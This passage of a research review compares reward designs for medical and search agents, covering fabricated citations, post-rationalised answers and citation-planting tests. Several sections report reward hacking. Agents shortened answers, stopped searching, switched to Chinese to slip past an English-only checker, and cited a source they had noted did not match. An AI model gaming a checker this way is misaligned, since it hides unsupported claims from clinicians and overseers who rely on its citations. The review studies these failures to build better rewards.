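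The fabrication rate is the share of an agent's claims that have no citation or whose cited results don't support them, as judged by GPT-5.5. Even a true claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation. Across the systems in the study, between 2% and 28% of claims had no citation. Evidence completeness is the F1 score between the agent's claims and the physicians' list. It falls when the agent leaves out listed claims or adds others.

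| Version | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| 7B, outcome-only reward | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| 7B, full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| 14B, SFT | 73.5 | 15.2 | 66.8 |
| 14B, outcome-only reward | 77.8 | 30.5 | 59.5 |
| 14B, full reward | 78.4 | 4.3 | 85.1 |

If claims failed independently at these rates, a summary of three claims would have support for all three 58% of the time with the 7B SFT version, 32% with the outcome-only version and 87% with the full version.

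The 7B results are averages over three training runs. The full version's lead of about half a point in accuracy is roughly the size of the variation between runs, so the citation reward probably didn't reduce accuracy, but the results don't show that it improved it. The 14B model showed the same pattern throughout, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on larger models.

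During outcome-only training, the average citation support score fell steadily while accuracy rose. With the full reward, both rose and levelled off after about 800 steps. Stopping the outcome-only run early would therefore have limited both the decline in citation support and the gain in accuracy.

A language model, GPT-5.5, judged the citations, so its errors could have distorted the comparison. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave similar fabrication rates for the three 7B versions: 17.2%, 32.5% and 5.2%. Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. They rejected 29.9% of the outcome-only version's claims and 5.2% of the full version's. The sample left out uncited claims and deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these rejection rates are better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

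In a separate test, three physicians rated answers without knowing which version had written them. They gave the full version an average of 4.32 out of 5 for its use of evidence and the outcome-only version 2.87, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Answering from memory

Chen and colleagues call this pattern "confident hallucination" and propose that post-rationalisation causes it. On their account, the outcome-only version learned to decide on an answer from memory and then attach evidence, even though the evidence summary comes before the answer in the output.

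One example concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack. The outcome-only version and the full version both correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. The outcome-only version made one search and wrote three claims, only one of which had a citation. One of the uncited claims was that empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. In that trial, the drug actually cut those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. The full version made three searches, found the trial and correctly reported the 38% as a reduction in those deaths.

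To test the explanation more generally, Chen and colleagues replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. In another condition, they replaced them with a message that the search had found nothing.

| 7B version | Normal evidence | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

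Irrelevant evidence lowered the full version's accuracy by about 17 percentage points, but the outcome-only version's by only 5. Relative to the SFT version, outcome-only training raised accuracy by 5 points with normal evidence, 8 points with irrelevant evidence and 10 points with none, so much of what the model learned worked without any evidence. Training with the full reward also raised accuracy by 5 points with normal evidence, but lowered it by 3 points both with irrelevant evidence and with none.

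The drops are less exact than they appear. The accuracies for normal evidence are identical to the averages on the full benchmarks, and two of them, 69.64% and 74.56%, are not possible scores on the 800 questions used for the other two columns. If those questions are easier or harder than the full benchmarks, every drop is off by some amount. This would not affect comparisons within the last two columns, where the outcome-only version beats the full version by 11 and 13 points.

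Those columns also show that when the search system fails, the full version, which relies on evidence, is much less accurate than the outcome-only one. A hospital with an unreliable search tool might prefer a model that can still answer from memory, though the hospital would then lack trustworthy citations.

The test supports the claim that the outcome-only version depends less on its evidence, but it does not fully explain why training reduced that dependence. Chen and colleagues argue that guessing from memory reaches correct answers with less effort than using evidence carefully. But an outcome-only reward does not penalise searches, so guessing from memory must have had some other advantage. Under the covariance formula in the previous section, selection lowers support only if unsupported attempts are correct more often than supported ones.

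At the start of reinforcement learning, evidence still helped on average, since the SFT version lost 8 points when it received irrelevant results. Answering from memory may have become more accurate than relying on evidence later, as the model practised thousands of exam questions. Alternatively, the weight changes that improved recall may also have weakened the model's citation habits. Comparing the accuracy of supported and unsupported attempts at several stages of training would help distinguish these explanations.

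### A rising average that hid the decline

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to rate each response from 0 to 5 on five dimensions. They call the average the Holistic Reliability Score.

| Dimension | SFT | Outcome-only reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
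| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

Outcome-only training raised the average across the five dimensions from 3.42 to 3.65, even though factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82. Three dimensions gained a total of 1.68 points, more than the 0.53 points lost across the other two.

With the other four ratings unchanged, factual support could have fallen much further, to 1.67, before the average dropped back to its SFT level. On the rating scale, 1 means the evidence supports very few claims, and 2 means many important claims lack support. A pipeline that accepted any version with a higher average would have accepted this one. The average also rose in the 14B model, from 3.58 to 3.62, as the fabrication rate doubled.

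An average is especially misleading when several of its parts measure related things. A more accurate model is also likely to seem more relevant and consistent, so one improvement can count three times. Factual support makes up only one fifth of the average, so a large fall in it can't cancel moderate gains in the rest.

Results on HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended health consultations, show that dimensions left out of a reward can change in different ways. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 of its consultations and their own scoring method, with scores from 0 to 100. The outcome-only version scored higher than the SFT version on accuracy (65.8 versus 56.3) and comprehensiveness (68.4 versus 59.2), but lower on communication (55.1 versus 57.2). The difference in safety (51.3 versus 50.5) was within the range expected from chance. Overall, the outcome-only version scored 4.4 points higher.

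The full reward did not include safety either, but the full version scored 64.5 on it. Requiring evidence for each claim may have stopped the agent from giving confident advice that its sources didn't support. GPT-5.5 also graded this test, and the scores are not comparable with official HealthBench results.

### How the gated reward works

The full reward has four terms:

R = g × r_acc + 0.2 × r_valid + 0.5 × r_faith + 0.1 × r_concise

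- r_acc is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- r_faith scores the evidence summary. The entailment model estimates how strongly each cited result supports a claim, and the claim receives the highest of these values. An uncited claim receives 0. If every claim scores above 0.7, r_faith is their average. If any claim does not, r_faith is −0.5.
- g is the gate. It equals 1 when r_faith is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns no accuracy credit unless every claim in the summary has support.
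- r_valid is the share of searches that returned something relevant to the query.
- r_concise is minus the share of the eight-search budget that the agent used.

Suppose an agent makes four searches and all return relevant results. Then r_valid is 1 and r_concise is −0.5. Suppose also that the summary's claims average 0.9 if it passes the support check.

| Attempt | Full reward | Outcome-only reward |
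|---|---|---|
| Correct, supported | 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 1.60 | 1 |
| Correct, unsupported | 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.05 = −0.10 | 1 |
| Wrong, supported | 0 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.60 | 0 |
| Wrong, unsupported | 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.05 = −0.10 | 0 |

The outcome-only reward gives the first two attempts the same score, while the full reward separates them by 1.70 points. The full reward also ranks a wrong answer with good evidence above a correct answer with poor evidence. This ranking makes sense if clinicians check the evidence before acting, because they can notice when it doesn't lead to the answer. It would make less sense in a quiz program, where only the answer matters.

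Suppose that GRPO compares eight attempts at one question. Two are correct and supported, four are correct but unsupported, one is wrong but supported, and one is wrong and unsupported. As in the Berlin example, an outcome-only reward gives all six correct attempts the same advantage, +0.58. With the full reward, the two correct and supported attempts get +1.65, the wrong but supported one gets +0.26, and the five unsupported ones get −0.71. Training with the full reward therefore discourages unsupported answers even when they are correct.

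If all eight attempts fail the support check, the gate removes the difference between correct and wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from the group about which answer is right. The starting model must therefore already write some fully supported summaries, which is one reason to begin with SFT on filtered examples.

The threshold applies to each claim separately, so strong claims can't make up for a weak one. Three claims with support of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.65 average 0.85, but r_faith is −0.5 because the last claim misses the threshold. Raising that claim's support from 0.65 to 0.71 would increase the total reward by about 1.7, while raising it from 0.71 to 1 would add only about 0.05. The reward therefore favours getting every claim past the threshold far more than strengthening support that already passes.

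The reward includes terms for search because the agent chooses its own evidence. It could run many searches and cite several results for each claim, on the chance that one supports it. The conciseness term discourages this only slightly, since each search lowers the reward by 0.0125. If the agent skips the search, it has no results to cite, so r_faith is −0.5 and the total is −0.25 even if the answer is correct.

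The reward does not require a complete summary. A single safe claim can satisfy the gate as well as five informative ones, and it has fewer chances to fail. The agent could have exploited this by writing less, but its evidence completeness rose from 65.1 to 82.6, along with the support that the reward did measure.

### What happened when parts were missing

Chen and colleagues retrained the 7B agent without individual parts of the method.

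| Training | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| No gate | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |
| No gate and no r_faith | 74.8 | 28.5 | 61.3 |
| No r_valid | 73.4 | 6.5 | 79.8 |
| No r_concise | 74.9 | 5.8 | 81.5 |

Without the gate, r_faith still rewards support, but a correct, unsupported attempt in the worked example scores 0.90 instead of −0.10. A wrong, supported attempt scores 0.60, so answering from memory remains worthwhile when the evidence doesn't lead to an answer. The fabrication rate rose to 12.8%, still below the SFT version's 16.5%.

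With both the gate and r_faith removed, the rate was 28.5%, close to the 31.8% of the outcome-only version. The two search terms therefore did little for citations by themselves, since an agent can run a few relevant searches and still ignore what it finds. Accuracy hardly changed in these tests, except in the one without r_valid, so a developer watching only accuracy would have had little reason to keep the gate or r_faith.

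The gate had to be combined with a sizeable weight on r_faith. When Chen and colleagues kept the gate but reduced that weight from 0.5 to 0.1, evidence completeness was only 65.3, about the same as after SFT. Raising the weight to 1 increased completeness to 86.2 but lowered accuracy to 74.1%, and the agent began to hedge its answers. The best weight therefore depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up for more complete evidence.

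The SFT stage also affected fabrication. During SFT, the model learned to predict its own reasoning, searches, claims and answers, but not the text of the search results. When Chen and colleagues trained it to predict the search results as well, the final agent's fabrication rate rose to 9.2%. They suggest that the model had partly memorised the evidence instead of learning to look it up.

### Whether the agent fooled the checker

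The agent might have learned to score well on the entailment model without improving its citations. This was possible because the entailment model caught only 84.2% of the unsupported claims in a sample of 200 annotated pairs. The final measurements used different judges, which is a good safeguard against tricks that work on only one model.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the agent was putting the expected answer into its search queries, writing claims too vague to be wrong, or copying its sources. The similarity between queries and answers was 0.41, compared with 0.38 after SFT. The full version named 2.3 medical entities per sentence, slightly more than the outcome-only version's 2.1. Its wording overlapped a little more with its sources than the SFT version's did (0.34 compared with 0.31), but far less than copying would produce. None of these results suggests widespread cheating.

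Another study of the same base model shows that rewarding support can fail. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four entailment checkers as part of the reward for a medical search agent. One checker based its verdicts on a language model's raw word probabilities and labelled more than 97% of claims neutral. Neutral claims did not affect the reward, so the checker gave the agent almost nothing to learn from.

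With a stronger checker, based on GPT-4o-mini, the agent took a series of shortcuts. It first shortened its average answer from 394 characters to 130, which left fewer claims that could be contradicted. After Ji and colleagues penalised short answers, the agent stopped searching in 98% of attempts. A bonus for searching fixed that, but in a later configuration with limits on searches and checks, the agent began to answer in Chinese, which the English-only checker was not designed to handle. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

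Ji and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their reward had no gate that withheld all credit for unsupported claims, so their results don't show that MedAgent-R1's reward would fail in the same way. But the results show that a checker's accuracy on a standard test is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because training changes the outputs it checks.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures whether the evidence supports a claim but can't force the agent to rely on that evidence. Their test with irrelevant results suggests that reliance increased anyway, at least for the final answers. The test doesn't show which citations influenced which claims, so some of the full version's well-supported citations could still be post-rationalised.

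### Other medical models rewarded for correct answers

Outcome-only rewards have had mixed effects in other medical systems. The closest match is a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer exam questions without searching. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained it using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and the required format. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 50.4%, while the average number of hallucinated claims per response, as counted by judge models, rose from 0.69 to 1.21. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 49.9% and hallucinated claims per response from 0.40 to 0.85.

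Extra length probably doesn't explain why hallucinations doubled on MedMCQA. Longer responses have more room for errors, which could inflate these counts, but the number of sound medical claims on MedMCQA barely changed, from 4.66 to 4.71. This model had no search tool, so unsupported claims can increase as accuracy improves even without retrieved evidence.

In a model that predicts outcomes from hospital records, the share of unsupported findings barely changed as accuracy rose. *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) trained the model to list findings from a patient's record before predicting death, a long stay or readmission. After SFT, 58.2% of the listed findings did not match the record. GRPO without any evidence terms left this share almost unchanged at 57.7%, but greatly improved the predictions, raising their score from 0.658 to 0.867 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking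 of patients by risk. With the evidence terms, the unsupported share fell to 44.0% and the score was practically the same, at 0.866.

Shin and Kim also tested whether the model's predictions relied on the findings it cited. They hid the record entries behind those findings from one part of the model's input and compared the effect with hiding similar uncited entries. The predictions changed by about the same amount in both cases. Rewarding support had produced better-supported findings, but Shin and Kim found no sign that the predictions depended on them more than on other parts of the record. The model could still use a separate summary of the whole record, which may have made up for the hidden entries.

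In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from patient records, and the records' support for the models' reasoning rose. The paper's grounding score is the probability that the record supports the reasoning minus the probability that the record contradicts it, multiplied by 100. Training that rewarded only correct diagnoses and valid formatting raised the score from 45.3 to 56.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. It also raised the scores of two Gemma models, from 34.3 to 39.4 and from 21.5 to 25.8, but these gains are not much larger than the measurement error.

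Adding a grounding reward raised the three scores further, to 77.0, 54.0 and 38.0, but lowered the F1 score for diagnoses by 3 to 5 points compared with the correctness reward alone. The F1 score was still higher than that of the untrained models.

By contrast, *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) improved a medical search agent's accuracy by adding a reward for how well it sought, judged and applied evidence at each step. Compared with an outcome-only reward, average accuracy rose from 41.0% to 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The study doesn't show whether the outcome-only reward had made the models worse at using evidence, because it reports evidence scores only for the untrained models and those trained with evidence rewards.

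The effects on support may differ because a model can answer some questions from memory instead of from the evidence. Models have often already learned the answers to exam questions about well-known treatments, so they can become more accurate without reading their sources more carefully. But a model has to get a particular patient's test results from the record. Chen and colleagues likewise expect the decline to be worst where a model already knows many of the answers. These studies also used different models, starting points and measures of support, so comparing them can't isolate the role of memory. Training the same agent on familiar questions and on questions about facts newer than its original training data would test this explanation more directly.

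## Search agents rewarded for correct answers whose citations did not improve

The medical agent's fabrication rate does not show whether the agent relied on the sources it cited. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested this reliance in three search agents whose rewards did not depend on citations. When citing sources, the agents were about as easy to mislead as the model they all started from. Two other teams rewarded reasoning or citations, and their agents also became more accurate.

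### Planting words to move a citation

Wallat and colleagues designed the planting test, which has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from the answer and append them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage among its sources.
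4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

The passage the model originally cited stays in its input. If the citation recorded where the answer came from, a few stray words elsewhere should not change the citation.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about the actor that mentions the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from the model's answer to passage 4. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead.

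Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations. They used NaturalQuestions (NQ), a set of real user questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. When they planted the words in a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited, the model cited it for the statement 57% of the time. The figure was 12% for passages retrieved for unrelated questions. Both figures leave out reruns in which the original statement did not reappear. Counting those reruns lowers the 57% to 39%.

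Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add a citation without dropping the original ones. In one example, it kept two citations for the claim that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and added a third, to an article about a 1974 speech by Richard Nixon, after the article was altered to end with the actor's name. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so in their test a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original.

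They also added a control. A model might cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtracted the rate at which it cites the same passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

In the main test, the words go into a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. The control rate is zero by construction, because removing the words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer since it always chooses its most likely next word.

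The control matters more when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Because the answer already cited these passages, the base model cited them somewhere in its new answer 100% of the time even without the planted words. With the planted words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like a large effect without the control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence in question, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

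### Three agents and what their rewards counted

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search alternate between reasoning and searching before they answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested versions built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Agent | What the reward counted |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Whether the final answer exactly matched the reference |
| ReSearch | Word overlap between the answer and the reference, and correct formatting |
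| R-Search | Word overlap, correct formatting and the usefulness of extracted evidence |

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained this version with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. The other two agents used GRPO, which compares a group of attempts instead. The formatting term in *ReSearch* (2025) checks that the output has the right tags and a marked final answer.

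R-Search (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is not strictly an outcome-only agent. Before answering, it copied relevant text from its search results into an evidence section. A different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tried to answer the question from that section, and R-Search earned credit when this second answer was right. The credit does not depend on which document each piece of evidence came from. An agent could also earn it by writing the answer into the evidence section from memory.

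Training made the agents more accurate. Search-R1 matched the reference answer 38.5% of the time across seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.4% for the starting model with a single round of retrieval. When Zhao and colleagues removed R-Search's evidence section and the rewards for it, the 7B agent's answer scores fell by 0.1 to 2.5 points on all seven of their benchmarks.

None of the three training formats included a request for citations, and Search-R1 even instructed the model to answer without a detailed explanation. Training could therefore affect citations only indirectly, by changing weights that the model also uses when it cites.

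### How often the citations moved

For each question, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and the same instructions. The models had to end each sentence with one citation, or reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. About 500 questions came from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

The table gives the attributable rate in the main test, with each agent's difference from the base model in percentage points. A negative difference means the planted words moved the agent's citations less often than the base model's.

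| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% (−1.2) | 14.1% (+0.1) | 14.7% (+0.7) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% (+4.3) | 7.5% (−1.6) | 12.2% (+3.1) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% (−0.9) | 13.6% (−1.2) | 18.6% (+3.8) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% (+1.3) | 3.6% (+0.8) | 5.9% (+3.0) |

Of the twelve differences, only R-Search's increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search also scored higher than the base model on the other three datasets. But the RAGTruth increase fell to 1.8 points when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in unrelated passages and to 2.3 points when they counted citations anywhere in the answer, and neither was significant.

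The models also answered different sets of questions. On RAGTruth, R-Search gave 346 answers in the required format, compared with 291 from the base model. If the extra answers were to questions that the passages covered poorly, R-Search may have answered more of them from memory, which would raise its rate even if the way it cited sources had not changed.

The base model's rate also varies widely between datasets, from 2.9% on RAGTruth to 14.8% on HAGRID. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the type of text or the longer answers on RAGTruth caused the difference. A rate measured on one dataset therefore doesn't describe a model well in general.

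### How much the comparison rules out

The test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. An improvement of that size would halve the base model's rate on NQ and HAGRID and cut it by about three quarters on QAMPARI. It would be impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate starts at 2.9%.

Search-R1's confidence interval on NQ runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, so training might have halved the rate there or raised it by almost a third. On RAGTruth, the intervals for Search-R1 and ReSearch exclude any improvement larger than 0.7 points. Large improvements are therefore unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected on some of the Wikipedia datasets.

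These results apply to agents that could not search. Khan and Bhuyan turned retrieval off so that differences in the evidence would not affect the comparison. In normal use, an agent writes its own queries, and it might rely more on passages it searched for. The unfamiliar format may also have changed the agents' behaviour. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, while the base model declined 37%. If Search-R1 skipped the questions whose answers were hardest to cite, answering them would have lowered its rate.

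Khan and Bhuyan did not report how accurate the agents were with these fixed passages, so the contrast between better answers and unchanged citations combines results from two settings.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The agents both practised on search tasks and received rewards, and the comparison included no version of the base model trained by imitation on the same data. Practice could have improved citations while the rewards made them worse, or the reverse.

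A citation may also have moved because the model was following instructions. The instructions limited the models to the numbered passages, and the altered passage does contain words from the claim. In the Heath Ledger case, a reader could combine the planted fragment with the cartoon's references to the Joker and find partial support for the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened.

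Wallat and colleagues tested whether altered passages contained enough information to produce the claim. In cases where Command R+ had cited an altered passage, they gave the model only that passage. It reproduced the original statement 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited. The planted words probably didn't supply the whole claim in most cases, but they may have in some. This uncertainty affects the base model's rate more than the comparison between models, unless training also changed how literally the agents followed the instructions.

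Khan and Bhuyan suggest, but have not tried, adding the planting test to the reward, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. Their test always puts the words at the end of a passage, so an agent could learn to ignore passage endings instead of citing what it used. Varying the position would make that shortcut harder.

### Rewarding the reasoning between searches

Exact-match rewards can also leave faults in how agents search. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained this way sometimes skipped the search, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. They trained an agent called DeSA in two stages, first to retrieve text containing the right answer and then to give that answer. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this cut the rate of faulty searching from 23% to 7% and made the answers more accurate.

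An agent rewarded for better searching may still not use the results properly in its reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter DeSA agent with a Search-R1 agent on NQ. Their accuracy was similar, at 46.8% and 48.0%, but according to a judge model, DeSA's reasoning used the search results properly only 26% of the time, compared with 69% for Search-R1. The agents also had different starting models and training algorithms, so DeSA's search reward may not explain the gap.

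Xu and colleagues define three kinds of reasoning faithfulness:

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Think–search | Whether a search query follows from the reasoning just before it |
| Information–think | Whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results |
| Think–answer | Whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer |

All three compare one piece of text with another. Unlike the planting test, they aren't designed to test what caused the answer. They also don't measure citations. An agent could summarise its search results accurately and still cite the wrong passage.

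VERITAS, the training method in the same study, adds two of these measures to Search-R1's reward:

R = correct answer + 0.05 × information–think + 0.02 × think–answer

Xu and colleagues left out think–search because the agents already did well on it. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with faultless reasoning earns at most 0.07, while a correct answer with poor reasoning earns 1. The extra terms therefore matter mainly when attempts are equally correct.

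A 14-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate the judgements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores the information–think term. It agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples. The think–answer term checks whether the answer appears in the last piece of reasoning.

The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, in percent. All the agents use 7-billion-parameter models.

| Reward | Accuracy | Information–think | Think–search | Think–answer |
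|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 60.8 | 84.6 | 80.8 |
| Correctness and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 76.4 | 15.0 |
| Correctness and information–think | 44.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| Correctness and think–answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| Correctness and both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 85.6 | 87.0 |

Rewarding information–think alone improved think–answer as much as rewarding think–answer directly did, so these two dimensions helped each other. Think–search, which no version rewarded, hardly changed on average when Xu and colleagues added the information–think term, but it fell from 95.0% to 85.5% on NQ and rose by about 5 points on two other datasets.

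The agent with a format reward did much worse on all three measures, although its accuracy was slightly higher than Search-R1's. It often issued a new query without reasoning about the results of the last one. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

The version of VERITAS trained with the information–think reward was more accurate than Search-R1 on all seven benchmarks, but only by 1.6 points on average. Its average accuracy ranged from 44.2% to 44.6% across three repeat runs. Xu and colleagues did not retrain Search-R1 several times, so some of the gap could come from chance differences between runs.

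The improvement in information–think is harder to trust because the model that supplied the reward also scored the final agents. Some of the nine-point gain may reflect that model's scoring biases rather than better use of evidence. Its scores agreed with those of a human annotator, who judged outputs from before VERITAS training, so the agreement is only limited reassurance. The medical study avoided this problem by measuring citations with different judges.

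The timing of the extra reward also affected the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. VERITAS rewards only correctness during the first pass through the training data, then phases in the other terms. When Xu and colleagues included the information–think term from the start, information–think faithfulness was higher (76.6% rather than 69.7%), but accuracy was lower (43.3% rather than 44.7%). They interpret this as reward hacking. However, accuracy was no lower than Search-R1's, so if the higher faithfulness score is genuine, some users would prefer the agent trained this way.

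### Rewarding a connected chain of citations

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes citations part of the reward. The researchers trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters to solve long chains of clues. One question asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. To identify the road, the agent must start from a charity that raises money for three health organisations, then work through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway.

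An agent rewarded only for correct answers correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission and cited an article about the road. But it skipped the charity and the hospital, and in its reasoning it guessed that the city, which is Kingston, Ontario, might be Ottawa or St. Paul. Its citations supported what it wrote, but it had not shown that this was the road the question described.

Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) give credit for verifying the rest of the chain. Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements, with placeholders for the names that the agent must find. A judge model then checks the agent's final response, and a statement counts only if it meets three conditions:

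- The response names everything that the placeholders stand for.
- The pages that the response cites support the completed statement.
- Names shared with other supported statements connect it to the final answer.

The last condition stops an agent from collecting credit for facts that fit a clue but have nothing to do with its answer. Let r be the share of statements that meet all three conditions, and r_max the highest share among the attempts at the same question. The reward is:

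R = O × (0.7 + 0.3 × r / r_max)

O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question with ten statements, and its best attempts satisfy eight of them. A correct attempt earns 1 if it satisfies eight statements and 0.85 if it satisfies four, while a wrong attempt earns 0. If two attempts earn 1, two earn 0.85 and four earn 0, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.15, +0.83 and −0.99 respectively, so training still strongly favours a correct answer with incomplete evidence. If all eight attempts are correct, and half satisfy eight statements while the other half satisfy four, the advantages become +1 and −1, and the update depends entirely on evidence.

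This is the reverse of the medical agent's gate, which withheld credit for a correct answer unless the evidence passed. When Zhang and colleagues gave evidence credit to wrong answers too, the 4B agent's average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 27.1%. They explain that early groups contained few correct attempts, so training reinforced wrong attempts with some evidence. The medical reward also gave credit for well-supported wrong answers, but without this loss of accuracy. One likely reason is that the medical agent already answered about 70% of its questions correctly, so most groups would have contained correct attempts to learn from.

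Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with a limit of 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, then tested them with that limit and with double that limit. The table shows the agents' average accuracy across four search benchmarks.

| Agent | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 22.8% | 30.3% |
| 4B, outcome-only reward | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| 4B, CaRR | 32.8% | 36.6% |
| 30B, SFT | 29.3% | 37.6% |
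| 30B, outcome-only reward | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| 30B, CaRR | 38.2% | 43.0% |

Outcome-only training improved accuracy within the limit used for training, but at twice that limit both outcome-only agents were slightly less accurate than the SFT agents they had started from. Attempts that ran over the limit earned no reward during training, so every extra check risked losing the reward. As training went on, the outcome-only agents made fewer tool calls and often answered from the last few clues. This shortcut suited a tight limit, and the agents gained little from a larger one. The CaRR agents made more tool calls as training continued.

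The outcome-only agent's citations also got worse. On a set of questions that all the 30B agents solved, Zhang and colleagues counted how many statements in each chain the citations covered. The chains averaged 10.1 statements.

| 30B agent | Pages cited | Statements supported | Supported and connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome-only reward | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
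| CaRR | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

These differences are small and have no error margins, but the outcome-only agent's decline is in the same direction as the medical result. The outcome-only and medical agents both wrote citations during training, whereas the three agents in Khan and Bhuyan's test did not. This may explain why only the outcome-only and medical agents got worse, because their training could reinforce answers with fewer or weaker citations. But the studies also measured different things, so a direct test would need to train the same agent with and without citations in its answers and apply the same measure to both.

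The design of the evidence reward also affected accuracy. When statements did not have to connect to the answer, the 4B agent's average at 128,000 tokens fell from 36.6% to 31.9%, because the agent found names that fitted isolated clues. Raising the weight on evidence from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average to 32.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger weight distracted the agent from finding the right answer.

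CaRR also improved the agent's research reports, although it did not train report writing directly. On DeepResearch Bench, which scores such reports, the 30B CaRR agent scored 42.0, compared with 39.3 for the outcome-only agent and 37.5 after SFT. Outcome-only training therefore raised report scores even though it reduced the evidence the agent cited for the puzzles.

CaRR checks whether cited pages support the statements, not whether the agent relied on those pages, and Zhang and colleagues did not run a planting test. Their judge model agreed with human reviewers on 95% of 164 statements, but the statements came from the SFT agent, before training could teach an agent to exploit the judge's mistakes. One successful run shows how an agent might try to exploit them. A clue described a spy who accidentally blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The CaRR agent found an article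 in which an old acquaintance had recognised the spy. It noted in its reasoning that this did not match the clue, but cited the article anyway.

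## A database agent whose use of evidence improved under a correctness-only reward

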